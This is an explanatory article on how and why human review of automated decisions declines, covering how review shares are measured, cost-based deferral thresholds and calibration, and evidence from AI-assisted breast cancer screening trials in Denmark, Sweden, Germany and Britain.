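# The decline of human review in automated decision systems

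## What counts as human review and how its share is measured

Automated decision systems are computer programs that decide individual cases or recommend decisions, such as whether a bank grants a loan, a post stays online, or a scan needs a doctor's attention. Some use machine learning, and others apply fixed rules. When a system is new, staff usually check most or all of its outputs, but they tend to check fewer over time. How far checking has declined in any field, and whether the decline did harm, depends a good deal on what counts as a check.

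### One application, four places for a person

Ana, an invented applicant, asks an online lender for $6,000. The lender's software estimates her chance of repaying and compares it with a routing threshold, the score that separates cases the system decides from cases it passes to a person. If her score falls in the doubtful middle, a loan officer opens her file before any decision, reads her payslips, and approves or refuses the loan. If her score is comfortably high but a second program raises a flag, a signal that the case may be fraudulent, because her address does not match her bank's records, an analyst phones her. If the software refuses her outright and she complains, someone on the appeals desk becomes the first person to read the file. Or nobody looks at it until spring, when an auditor pulls fifty closed files at random, including Ana's, and notices that the software misread her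 income.

On an ordinary day none of this happens, and Ana has her answer in a minute or two.

Human review means that a person examines an individual case and can change its outcome, before or after the decision takes effect. An officer, analyst or appeals clerk who does this qualifies. An auditor qualifies only if she can reopen individual cases. If she can only report faults to the engineers, later applicants benefit, but an applicant who has already been refused does not. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws a similar distinction: someone who checks the logs every week can change how the system decides in future, but not a decision that has already taken effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, in which a person halts or overrides single outputs, from the work of designers who monitor aggregate behaviour and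 compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts. That wider work may prevent more harm than reviewing individual cases, but it needs a separate count because a firm can expand it while the number of cases anyone reviews falls to zero.

The four places also differ in which cases they can catch. Review after a flag covers only cases the software found doubtful. *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) makes this point about social networks, where software picks out suspect posts and then selects which of those a moderator sees. Appeals cover only people who know that a decision was made and contest it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns that many people do not know. A random audit, meaning human review of cases drawn by chance, is the only one of the four that reaches cases where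 the software was confident and nobody complained.

Data protection law defines human review more narrowly. A solely automated decision is one made without meaningful human involvement, which means review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. Draft guidance from the United Kingdom's regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), adds that the person must step in before the organisation applies the decision. It also rules out occasional spot checks, because no person was involved in the unchecked cases. So if the software refuses Ana and a clerk reads her file on appeal, she has had human review, but the original refusal was still solely automated.

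### Three ways review can shrink

The review share is the fraction of all decisions of one kind that receive human review. It reflects a drop in the proportion of cases that reach a person, but not a drop in the number of people who examine each reviewed case or the time each person spends on it. Suppose Ana's lender receives 1,000 applications a day, and at first two officers each spend three minutes reading every application.

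| Arrangement | Applications read | Officers per application | Minutes per officer | Review share | Staff hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 100% | 100 |
| Fewer cases | 400 | 2 | 3 | 40% | 40 |
| Fewer people | 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 100% | 50 |
| Less time | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 33 |

Two of the three cuts leave the review share at 100%, and one of those two removes two-thirds of the work. The share can also rise while total review time falls. If the lender that reads 400 applications starts reading 600 but spends one minute on each instead of three, its review share rises from 40% to 60% and its staff hours halve, from 20 to 10.

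Real records seldom let anyone separate these movements, but one from software engineering does so fairly well. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized company whose engineers submit each change to the code as a "pull request", which colleagues can examine before it goes in. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI tools. The share of changes that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. Reviews in which the reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% of changes to about 21%, while approvals without any comment held at about 50%. Nearly all of the loss, then, came out of the reviews where somebody had something to say. (A silent approval may of course follow a careful reading, so the comment is only a rough sign of attention.)

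The same record shows that the share of changes reviewed by people can fall even when people review more changes. The number they reviewed more than doubled (3.1 × 0.68 ÷ 0.89 is about 2.4), but the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold. The company had 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of changes per reviewer about doubled.

### Shares of what?

Most published figures are not review shares in the sense above. Companies report whatever ratio suits their business, and the ratios have different denominators.

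Upstart (2026), an American lending marketplace, reported a "Percentage of Loans Fully Automated" of 91% for the quarter to June 2026. The denominator is loans made. Only 19.7% of the rate inquiries that Upstart judged legitimate became loans that quarter, so the 91% leaves out roughly four in five inquiries, including those from everyone it turned down. It also leaves out Upstart's revolving credit line. For car loans and home-equity lines, it covers only the steps up to approval, because local rules and outside parties require human action before the money moves. The definition considers human involvement by Upstart, but not by a partner bank or a car dealer. These limits do not make the figure wrong, but they mean that the remaining 9% cannot be treated as the review share for people who ask for credit.

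Social networks often publish the share of removals made by software, but this doesn't measure how much people review. On a platform with 10 million posts a month, software might remove 95,000 unaided, while moderators review 50,000 others, remove 5,000 and leave 45,000 up. Software would then have made 95% of the removals, and people would have reviewed 0.5% of the posts. If software deleted another 100,000 posts during a wave of spam the next month, its share of removals would rise to 97.5%, even though the moderators did the same work as before.

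Online shops tend to report a third kind of figure, the share of all orders that staff screen by hand. So the removals figure covers only adverse outcomes, the loans figure covers only favourable ones, and the orders figure covers both. Because of these differences, comparing the three figures would not show which industry relies most on people. Each figure can be compared only with its own past values, and only while the publisher keeps the same definition.

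The Merchant Risk Council (2026), a trade association for payments and fraud staff, bases its yearly report on answers from 1,278 merchant professionals in 37 countries. Because such a survey samples people rather than orders, a plain average of the answers gives a small shop the same weight as a giant one. That average describes what a typical merchant does, but measuring the chance that a person looks at a typical order requires weighting by orders. Suppose nine shops with 1,000 orders each review 20% of them, and one retailer with 91,000 orders reviews 1%. The average over firms is 18.1%, while the share weighted by orders is 2.7%. If the big retailer then stops reviewing altogether, the average over firms falls only to 18%, even though a third of all reviews have disappeared.

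### Approvals and refusals

An overall share can also hide which decisions lost their reviewer. If Ana's lender removes human reviewers from approvals, mistakes hurt the lender first, because it hands money to fraudsters, though borrowers who cannot afford their loans suffer as well. If it removes them from refusals, mistakes leave sound applicants without loans. Bad refusals are also harder to find than bad approvals, which show up in the accounts as defaults. A refused applicant has no repayment record, so the lender learns of the mistake only through an appeal or a random audit. The harm depends on the type of error in medicine too, where a wrongly cleared scan delays a patient's treatment, while a false alarm brings a healthy person in for needless tests.

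The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer whose recruitment tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The recruiting manager is trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button each time. With 100 greens and 900 reds, counting clicks would give a human review share of 100%, while counting meaningful involvement would give 10%, because only the green candidates received it.

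### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Human review is usually called "human in the loop", but writers use the phrase for jobs with little in common. Baum and Laux mention a worker who labels training examples and a manager who could, in theory, overrule a hiring recommendation. They propose distinguishing such cases by asking whether a decision would still emerge if the person did nothing. If not, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If a decision would emerge anyway, but the person can stop or change it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch.

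Ana's officer is a gate if the system waits for a signature, and a switch if the refusal goes out after ten minutes unless somebody objects. The two screens might look identical, but unread files pile up behind a gate until someone hires staff or lowers the standard of reading, while with a switch they become decisions without being read. A gate also puts the review share at 100%, at least on paper, because every decision needs a signature. With a switch, only the cases the person actually opens should count as reviewed, and time spent watching a dashboard should not count.

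With less direct involvement, a person may set the system's goals and look only at aggregate results, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls "over the loop". In an out-of-the-loop system, nobody intervenes while it runs. The same work recommends combining these arrangements according to the stakes, with a person approving each decision that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people.

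A reviewer who acts as a gate may still have little power. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes people who can only halt a process from people who choose its result, using route planning as an example. One driver may accept or reject a single route, another may choose among several, and a third may plan the trip with the machine, starting with the destination. A log would record all three as having reviewed the route. Reviewers at a gate may also pay little attention, because they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when their own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person at a switch may protect people better than a gatekeeper who approves everything.

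In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to "on the loop". One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to keep people in the loop at the start and "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew.

### Less review is not always worse

That release does not necessarily do damage. The EDPS cautions that adding a person does not by itself produce better outcomes, and Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own. Suppose a lender's software gets 20 decisions in 1,000 wrong, and reviewers correct 10 of those but overturn 15 that were right. The lender has paid for review and ended up with 25 errors, five more than the software made alone. With better reviewers or worse software, review can reduce the number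 of errors instead.

Each case should therefore be checked both for a fall in the share of human review and for a change in outcomes. At the software company, the share clearly fell. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that engineers later had to undo, and no sign that AI-written changes were followed by extra bug fixes from their authors in the next two weeks. They read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures don't capture some defects, outages, and code that becomes harder to maintain.

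## How a threshold decides which cases a person sees

The share of cases that people review at Ana's lender depends on where the routing threshold is set and how many cases fall on each side of it. Those numbers can change without anyone deciding that people should review less.

### From a score to a reader

The model turns Ana's application into a score, say 640. To interpret the score, the lender's analysts look up past borrowers who scored near 640. They find that 6 in 100 defaulted, so they estimate a 6% chance that approving Ana would be a mistake. That is above the lender's 5% threshold, so her file goes to an officer. An applicant who scores 700, where only 1 borrower in 100 defaulted, is approved without anyone reading her file.

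Because the software can refuse as well as approve, it needs two cut-offs. It approves applicants above the upper one, refuses those below the lower one, and leaves the middle to people. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the same arrangement on social platforms, where software removes posts it scores as clearly harmful, keeps those it scores as clearly harmless, and queues the rest for review. Lykouris and Weng point out that review is most likely to change the decision near the middle only if all kinds of post are equally unpredictable. A kind that is harmless on average but varies a lot may need review more than a borderline kind that varies little.

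### When a review pays

One way to place a cut-off is to compare what a review costs with what it saves. Let p be the chance that the system is wrong about a case, L the cost of an error, r the chance that a reviewer corrects the error, and c the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, it falls to p × (1 − r) × L, but the lender also pays c. Review therefore pays when

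p × r × L > c, or equivalently p > c ÷ (r × L).

Suppose a review costs $4, an error costs $120, and reviewers correct 70% of the errors they see. The threshold for sending a case to a person is then an error probability of 4 ÷ (0.7 × 120), or about 4.8%. If a case has a 6% chance of error, a $4 review prevents an average of $5.04 in error costs, so an officer reads it.

If reviewers correct only 35% of errors, the threshold doubles to about 9.5% and Ana's file goes unread. If instead a review costs $1, the threshold drops to about 1.2%, and many more files are worth opening. A lender that hurries its officers may make them miss more errors, which raises the threshold and leaves them with fewer files to review.

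The formula also leaves out sound decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. If officers overturn 2% of the sound decisions they read, and each error costs the same $120, the threshold rises from 4.8% to about 7.4%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tests a fuller version of the rule on a model that judges whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon on a given day. It shows that passing cases to a person raises accuracy only if the person is right more often than the model on those same cases. The model was right on about 93% of the days it passed on, so a simulated reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%.

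Now suppose Ana's lender keeps its 4.8% threshold and installs a better model. It receives 1,000 applications a day, in four bands of risk.

| Chance that the system is wrong | Cases, old model | Cases, new model | Does an officer read them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 800 | No |
| 3% | 200 | 100 | No |
| 10% | 200 | 70 | Yes |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | Yes |
| **Cases read** | **300** | **100** | |
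| **Errors before review** | **61** | **27** | |
| **Errors left after review** | **26** | **about 16** | |

The review share falls from 30% to 10%, although the cost of a review, the skill of the officers and the threshold stay the same. Managers can also move the threshold, as a Danish breast-screening programme did, but here they did not need to. Applicants benefit too, because there are about ten fewer errors a day. The number of errors that no officer sees is 11 under both models.

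### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rule for rejecting a case instead of classifying it, and related the error rate to the share of cases rejected. For a yes-or-no question, the rule gives the two cut-offs described above. If a rejection is counted as a fifth as bad as an error, the system answers yes when the estimated chance of yes is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and rejects everything between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that it makes no difference whether the true chance is 88% or 96%. The model only has to place each case on the correct side of the cut-offs.

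Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, whoever decides the case next. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected that the person who decides the rejected cases is better at some than at others. They proposed "learning to defer", in which training penalises the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it passes on. Chow's kind of rejection is the special case in which the person does equally well on everything. Their example is a skin-cancer model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. An ordinary reject rule would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should keep them, however low its confidence. By the same reasoning, a model should defer less often on a group of people against whom the human decision-maker is biased.

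Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gave a procedure that uses only samples of the expert's decisions to train a classifier together with a "rejector", which chooses between the classifier and the expert. If reviews are free and all errors are equally serious, the ideal rejector defers when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right, a rule restated in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026). A classifier with a 60% chance of being right should therefore keep a case that the expert has a 55% chance of getting right.

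Dividing cases between an algorithm and people can produce fewer errors than either would make alone. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) examined this using photographs of the retina that doctors grade for diabetic eye disease. Doctors erred on roughly 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on 4%, but the algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images and a great many on a small set. When the algorithm handled the easy images and the doctors' freed effort went to the rest, so that several doctors judged each one, the error rate fell to about 3.5%. Organisations that review a smaller share of cases do not usually use the savings to assign more people to each reviewed case.

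More recent work no longer assumes a single expert who never tires. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for predicting whether each member of a team would judge a given case correctly. The method learns from records in which only one person judged each case. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers' performance as varying with the work they have already done. It also sets lower and upper limits on the share of cases that people receive. In one setting these are 55% and 65%, which leaves about 40% of cases to the software. A lower limit like this could keep people's share from falling below a set level however good the model became, but the organisation would have to accept some reviews that the rule above would not justify.

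### When staff numbers set the threshold

Many organisations first work out how many cases their staff can review, then set the threshold to send them that number. The share of cases reviewed is then staff capacity divided by total case volume.

Suppose Ana's lender still uses its old model and its officers can read 300 files a day. If applications triple to 3,000, the share they read drops from 30% to 10%, the same fall as with the better model but for a worse reason. The officers read the 300 riskiest files and leave another 600 unread that each have a 10% chance of error, although reading one would save $8.40 and cost $4. If the lender set its threshold by cost, it would hire people to read all 900, and the share would stay at 30%. Because it sets the threshold by capacity, it forgoes $2,640 a day, and its routing reports may not show the loss.

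Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for mid-2023, 60 billion posts a month for about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million each. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Facebook researchers, treats reviewer time as fixed and aims to get the most "review value" from it, based on how many people will probably see a post, how severe the harm is and how long the review takes. The paper also shows why managers avoid filling every minute of reviewers' time. In one simulation, a change in assignments raised the share of that time in use from 96.4% to 99.6%, but the average time to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343.

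*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) builds this congestion into the threshold. Each case sent to a person delays the cases behind it, so the paper's rule adds the expected delay to the cost of review. As the queue grows, a case must be more uncertain to be sent to a person, and when the queue is full, no more cases are sent. Under this rule, whether a person reads Ana's application would depend partly on how many other people applied that morning.

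When only a fixed number of cases can be reviewed, ranking them by risk alone wastes some reviews, because reviewers cannot fix every error they find. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two queues on 720 machine-written answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to check a fifth. Both queues caught about 40% of the wrong answers. The queue ranked by risk caught about 43 that a reviewer could fix from the available evidence, while the one that also weighed repairability and impact caught about 102. The researchers created the errors and decided in advance which kinds counted as fixable, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real workplaces. In a breakdown of one run, the queue that weighed repairability also left out every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence, because such errors are hard to fix.

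### When the scores mislead

A cost-based threshold works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among the cases to which it gives a 5% chance of error, about 5 in 100 turn out wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Guo and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), found that neural networks had become less well calibrated even as they made fewer mistakes.

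Overconfidence lowers the review share in the same way as real improvement. The lender's old model had 200 cases with a 10% chance of error. If an update scored them at 3% but got just as many wrong, officers would read 100 files instead of 300, as with the better model, but the errors that nobody sees would rise from 11 a day to 31. The lender could not distinguish the two updates from the review share alone.

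In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six older, fairly small general-purpose language models as content moderators and found all of them overconfident. Scaling each model's confidence scores by a single fitted number cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. This correction doesn't change the order of the cases, so it matters to an organisation with a 4.8% cut-off but not to one whose staff read the 300 most doubtful files. The second organisation depends on the model being less confident in the cases it gets wrong. When Hu set aside the least confident half of cases for human review, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for one model, but only from about 32% to 25% for another.

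Calibration also fails when a model meets unfamiliar data. Yu and colleagues tested Chow's rule, which relies on the model's own confidence. On familiar data it did well, and beat a more elaborate estimate of risk on cost. When they moved the model to ten other river stations, the model was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days, but Chow's rule sent only 8% to 36% of days to a person. An added check for unfamiliar data flagged every day at every station, which amounts to full human review until someone recalibrates the model.

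Such mistakes can persist because people don't correct the cases that the system decides itself. Saketos and colleagues describe how a few lucky early results can make a model look more reliable than it is. The system then stops sending cases to people and never collects the evidence that would expose the mistake. They propose assuming the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviews so far. If reviewers have the capacity, the share of cases they review then starts high and falls as evidence accumulates. This is a sound reason for the decline in review seen in many organisations, provided that they use the early reviews to measure accuracy.

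Another problem with multiplying p by r is that the two are not independent. Routing gives reviewers the hard cases, so a correction rate measured on ordinary files will probably be too high. The mix of cases can also affect reviewers' accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. When set to defer a tenth of all scans, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. The team then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into two types. Those who received a heavily lopsided queue were less accurate on whichever type was more common in it, perhaps because they expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. The task needed no expertise, so professionals might be less affected, but an r measured before deferral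 begins may not hold afterwards.

### Whose losses count

Somebody has to choose the value of L, and the choice has a large effect on the share of cases a person reviews. When Yu and colleagues raised the penalty for missing a dangerously warm day from 1 to 500 times the penalty for a review, the share of days sent to a person rose from 1.7% to 44%, where it levelled off. The two kinds of error can also have separate values. In their main example, the penalty is 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. If the reviewer is always right, a "safe" verdict then needs checking when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a "too warm" verdict only when that chance exceeds 33%.

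Organisations tend to know their own losses best. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built a routing system for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*, a study led by researchers at the American company Zefr. They estimated the cost of a mistake from the business the company would lose if customers left over undetected errors, and the cost of a review from reviewers' hourly pay. A review came to about 64% of the cost of a mistake. By the rule above, even a perfect reviewer would be worth using only when the software was more likely wrong than right. The cut-off that worked best in their tests was near 50%. The team was comparing routing methods, and reports that other cost ratios did not change the ranking. Harm to a person who sees a violent video, or whose lawful post is removed, counts towards the estimated cost of a mistake only if it drives a customer away.

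Suppose the 1,000 cases under the lender's old model are all refusals. A wrongful refusal costs the lender $20 in profit and the applicant $100, because she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. If the lender counts both losses, the threshold is 4.8% and officers read 300 files. If it counts only its own, the threshold rises to about 28.6% and they read 100. With the better model, they read 30. If the lender's own loss were $5, a $4 review would not be worthwhile even for a refusal that was certainly wrong, because the expected saving would be only $3.50.

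A lender that counts only its own losses will tend to keep its reviewers on approvals and withdraw them from refusals, because wrong approvals cost it its own money. Anything that makes the lender pay for the applicant's loss has the opposite effect. If wrongly refused applicants could recover $40 each on average, L would rise from $20 to $60 and the threshold would fall to about 9.5%. Under the old model, officers would again read all 300 files.

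## Radiology: from two readers to one, and now to none

Breast screening shows unusually clearly what happens when people stop reading some of the cases, because programmes record who read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and later learn which cancers the readers missed. Most European countries use double reading, in which two radiologists examine the same image independently. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* notes that double reading detects more cancers than single reading. The work is also repetitive. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that German screening finds a cancer in about 6 women in 1,000, so a radiologist may read a hundred or more examinations without seeing one.

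### Reordering the queue and shortening it

Radiologists use the word "triage" for two arrangements that affect human review very differently. In one, software moves suspicious images to the top of the worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their next case. A radiologist still reads every image, but patients whose images look normal wait longer. *The AI Bouncer at the X-Ray Club*, a blog article on chest X-ray software, describes a study by Xin Hui and colleagues (2024), which found that triage into normal, non-urgent and urgent films cut the time to a report by 77%.

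Software can also remove a reading, so that one radiologist examines an image instead of two, or none does instead of one. In autonomous reporting, the software issues the final report and no radiologist reads the image. A mistake in reordering delays a diagnosis until someone reaches the bottom of the queue, but a mistake in autonomous breast screening may delay it until the woman notices a lump or returns for her next appointment two or three years later.

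### From marks to scores

Computer-aided detection, which companies have sold since about 2000, marked places on an image for the radiologist to inspect. This gave the radiologist more to look at and could not eliminate any readings. In *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, the radiologists Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald recall a landmark study that found no gain in accuracy from these marks after decades of clinical use.

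Deep learning made it practical to score a whole examination. The German company Vara trained and tested its models on more than 2 million mammograms, including over 200,000 on which radiologists had outlined findings. The software combines the scores for each image into one score between 0 and 1 for how suspicious the examination is. Vara's engineers set one threshold for this score so that about 60% of examinations would count as normal, and another so that about 1.5% would trigger a warning.

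### Denmark keeps one reader

The Capital Region of Denmark, which has about 220,000 women in the main age group for breast cancer screening, wanted to reduce its radiologists' workload without losing quality. Vejborg (2026), who heads the screening programme, describes its approach in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*. Her team and university researchers first ran the AI software on 114,421 examinations from 2014 and 2015 whose outcomes they already knew.

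In a simulated programme with no radiologists, software set to catch as many cancers as the radiologists had would have recalled 5,825 healthy women for further tests, against 2,107 under double reading. In a mixed design, the software alone read the lowest-risk images and sent women with extremely high scores straight to further tests, while two radiologists read the rest. Compared with double reading, this design cut false alarms by a quarter, but the share of cancers caught fell from 70.8% to 69.7%, a difference of about 12 of the 1,118 cancers in the sample.

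The region then introduced a more cautious design than the one it had simulated. From 18 November 2021, the software replaced one of the two readers for women who scored below 36 out of 100, and a radiologist remained the other. If the two disagreed, the case went to a consensus list, where a radiologist always decided. Women with higher scores still had two radiologists. On 3 May 2022, the region raised the threshold so that single reading by a radiologist covered everyone the software classed as low-risk.

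By the end of 2022, 53,438 of 79,270 examinations (67%) had gone to a single radiologist. Radiologists still reviewed every examination, but the average number of readings per examination fell from 2 to about 1.33, reducing their reading work by a third.

Screening quality did not visibly decline. The Danish researchers compared about 61,000 women screened before the change with about 58,000 screened after it. According to RSNA, the detection rate rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. The software probably does not explain all of the improvement. According to Vejborg's figures, the programme recalled 3.09% of women in the year before the change, but 2.5% in the previous screening round. The rate with AI was 2.46%, so most of the apparent improvement in recalls was a return to the earlier level.

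The rise in detection should be discounted similarly. The error margins in Vejborg's breakdown suggest that women in the AI period had typically waited longer since their last screening, which gives tumours more time to appear. Among women with similar waits, detection was still higher with AI, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of three groups. A larger share of the cancers in the AI period were also ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that might never have caused harm. Follow-up lasted only 180 days, too short to count the cancers that screening had missed.

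### Fourteen cancers

In the low-risk group, the remaining radiologist's readings led to 215 recalls, and 14 of the recalled women had cancer. Without this reader, the region would have spared 201 women without cancer a return visit, but missed those 14 cancers at screening. If the 0.82% detection rate held for the whole period, the programme found about 650 cancers, and the 14 were roughly 2% of them.

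At one to three minutes an examination, the radiologists spent between about 64 and 190 hours on low-risk images for each cancer they found. Vejborg estimates that one diagnostic examination takes as much work as 30 to 50 readings, so the 215 recalls added another 12% to 20% to that work. Whether this is too much for one cancer depends on what else the radiologists could have done with the time and how much worse the woman would have fared with a later diagnosis, neither of which the Danish figures measure.

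All 14 of the Danish cancers that the software missed were new or had changed since the woman's last examination. This may explain why it missed them, because only the radiologists could compare the new images with the old ones. Giving the software the old images is the obvious remedy, but it may not help. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which earlier images made no significant difference to how well another AI system separated women with cancer from women without it. That result covers all the women, though, and an improvement on a handful of cancers like the Danish 14 could easily be too small to show up in it.

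Some low-risk women will also have had cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed. These cancers matter for judging the software, but not for deciding whether to keep the last reader, who missed them too.

### Trials of single reading

MASAI, a randomised trial, can show whether single reading caused a change, which a before-and-after comparison cannot. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four Swedish sites randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either ordinary double reading or reading with AI. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes how one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. About 90% of examinations therefore had a single reader. The software also showed radiologists the suspicious areas.

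The researchers first checked safety in 80,033 women. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and *Augmentation or erosion?* gives cancer detection rates of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis found rates of 6.4 and 5.0. Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if some of them would have done harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next appointment.

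The full results, in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), show 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women screened with AI and 93 among 52,872 screened without it, or 12% fewer with AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the difference was not statistically significant, so the safe conclusion is that interval cancers did not become noticeably more common. Screening caught 81% of cancers in the AI group and 74% in the group without AI, with false-positive rates of 1.5% and 1.4% respectively.

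MASAI is strong evidence that a programme can drop the second reader for most women if it adds software like this. It does not isolate the effect of dropping the reader, because the AI group had fewer readings but also had images marked by the software. The marks may have helped readers find more cancers than the missing readers would have found, in which case two readers with marks might do even better.

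ScreenTrustCAD kept every reader and compared what different combinations of them would have detected. Two radiologists and an AI program each examined the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the radiologists did not see the AI's results. If the software scored an image above a set threshold, the image went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had chosen it. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports these totals.

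| Who read the image | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

The 269 cancers in the last row are those that at least one of the three readers detected, so the three together score 100% by definition, and cancers that all three missed are not counted. "AI alone" still involved radiologists, who discussed the images the software selected. The result supports using software to choose which women's images radiologists discuss, which would still leave most images unread by a radiologist.

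Britain is now running the largest trial so far, EDITH, which plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Announcements round the number of women up to nearly 700,000. In February 2025 the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave that April as the start, but recruitment began in Cambridge in November 2026, as The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) reported.

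The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups, to which whole clinic days are randomly assigned. In the first, two people read each image as usual. In the second, one person reads each image and the software then checks for anything that person missed. In the third, the software assesses each image first, then one person reads those it rates low-risk and two people read those it rates high-risk. Disagreements go to further human readers. Women can opt out and have two human readers without AI.

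EDITH will count as a success on detection if AI helps find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and as acceptable on recalls if it adds no more than two per 1,000. The main analysis will come before the researchers have counted interval cancers. Enrolment runs until November 2028 and the longer follow-up takes about three years, so results on missed cancers may not come before the end of 2031. Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, for the Xinhua news agency, that the health service will change its procedures only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as current practice. A person reads every image in all three groups, so even an excellent result would support using one human reader but not removing human readers altogether.

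### A certificate for no reader

In September 2026, Vara obtained European certification for its software to report mammograms it classes as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. At least one radiologist must read each of the others. The certificate covers organised screening, not patients with symptoms, and comes with a monitoring system that can return a clinic to full human reading.

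The Next Web objects that Vara's main evidence, the PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues, comes from a different use of the software. The study's second author is also Vara's chief technology officer. PRAIM covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites, and two radiologists read every examination. For each examination, a radiologist could choose whether to use Vara's viewer, which tagged unsuspicious examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software rated highly suspicious, a warning prompted the radiologist to look again.

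Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations when at least one of them used Vara's viewer and 5.7 when neither did, with slightly fewer recalls in the viewer group. These rates are statistically corrected because some radiologists read the normal-tagged examinations in the viewer and then switched to other software for the harder ones, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The uncorrected rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Two radiologists still read each examination, but they spent less time on those tagged normal, at a median of 16 seconds against 30 for those with neither a tag nor a warning.

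PRAIM did not test autonomous reporting in practice, as The Next Web notes, but Eisemann and colleagues simulated it by assuming that nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations and counting any cancers found in them as missed. In the simulation, reading work fell by 57%. The detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls were 15% lower. When radiologists read everything, the detection rate was 17.6% higher.

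That partly answers the objection, though the 16.7% combines gains for some women with losses for others. Warnings on suspicious images led to 204 cancer diagnoses, but a programme could keep those warnings and still have someone read the images tagged as normal. Radiologists' findings in those normal-tagged images are a better measure of the effect of removing the last reader.

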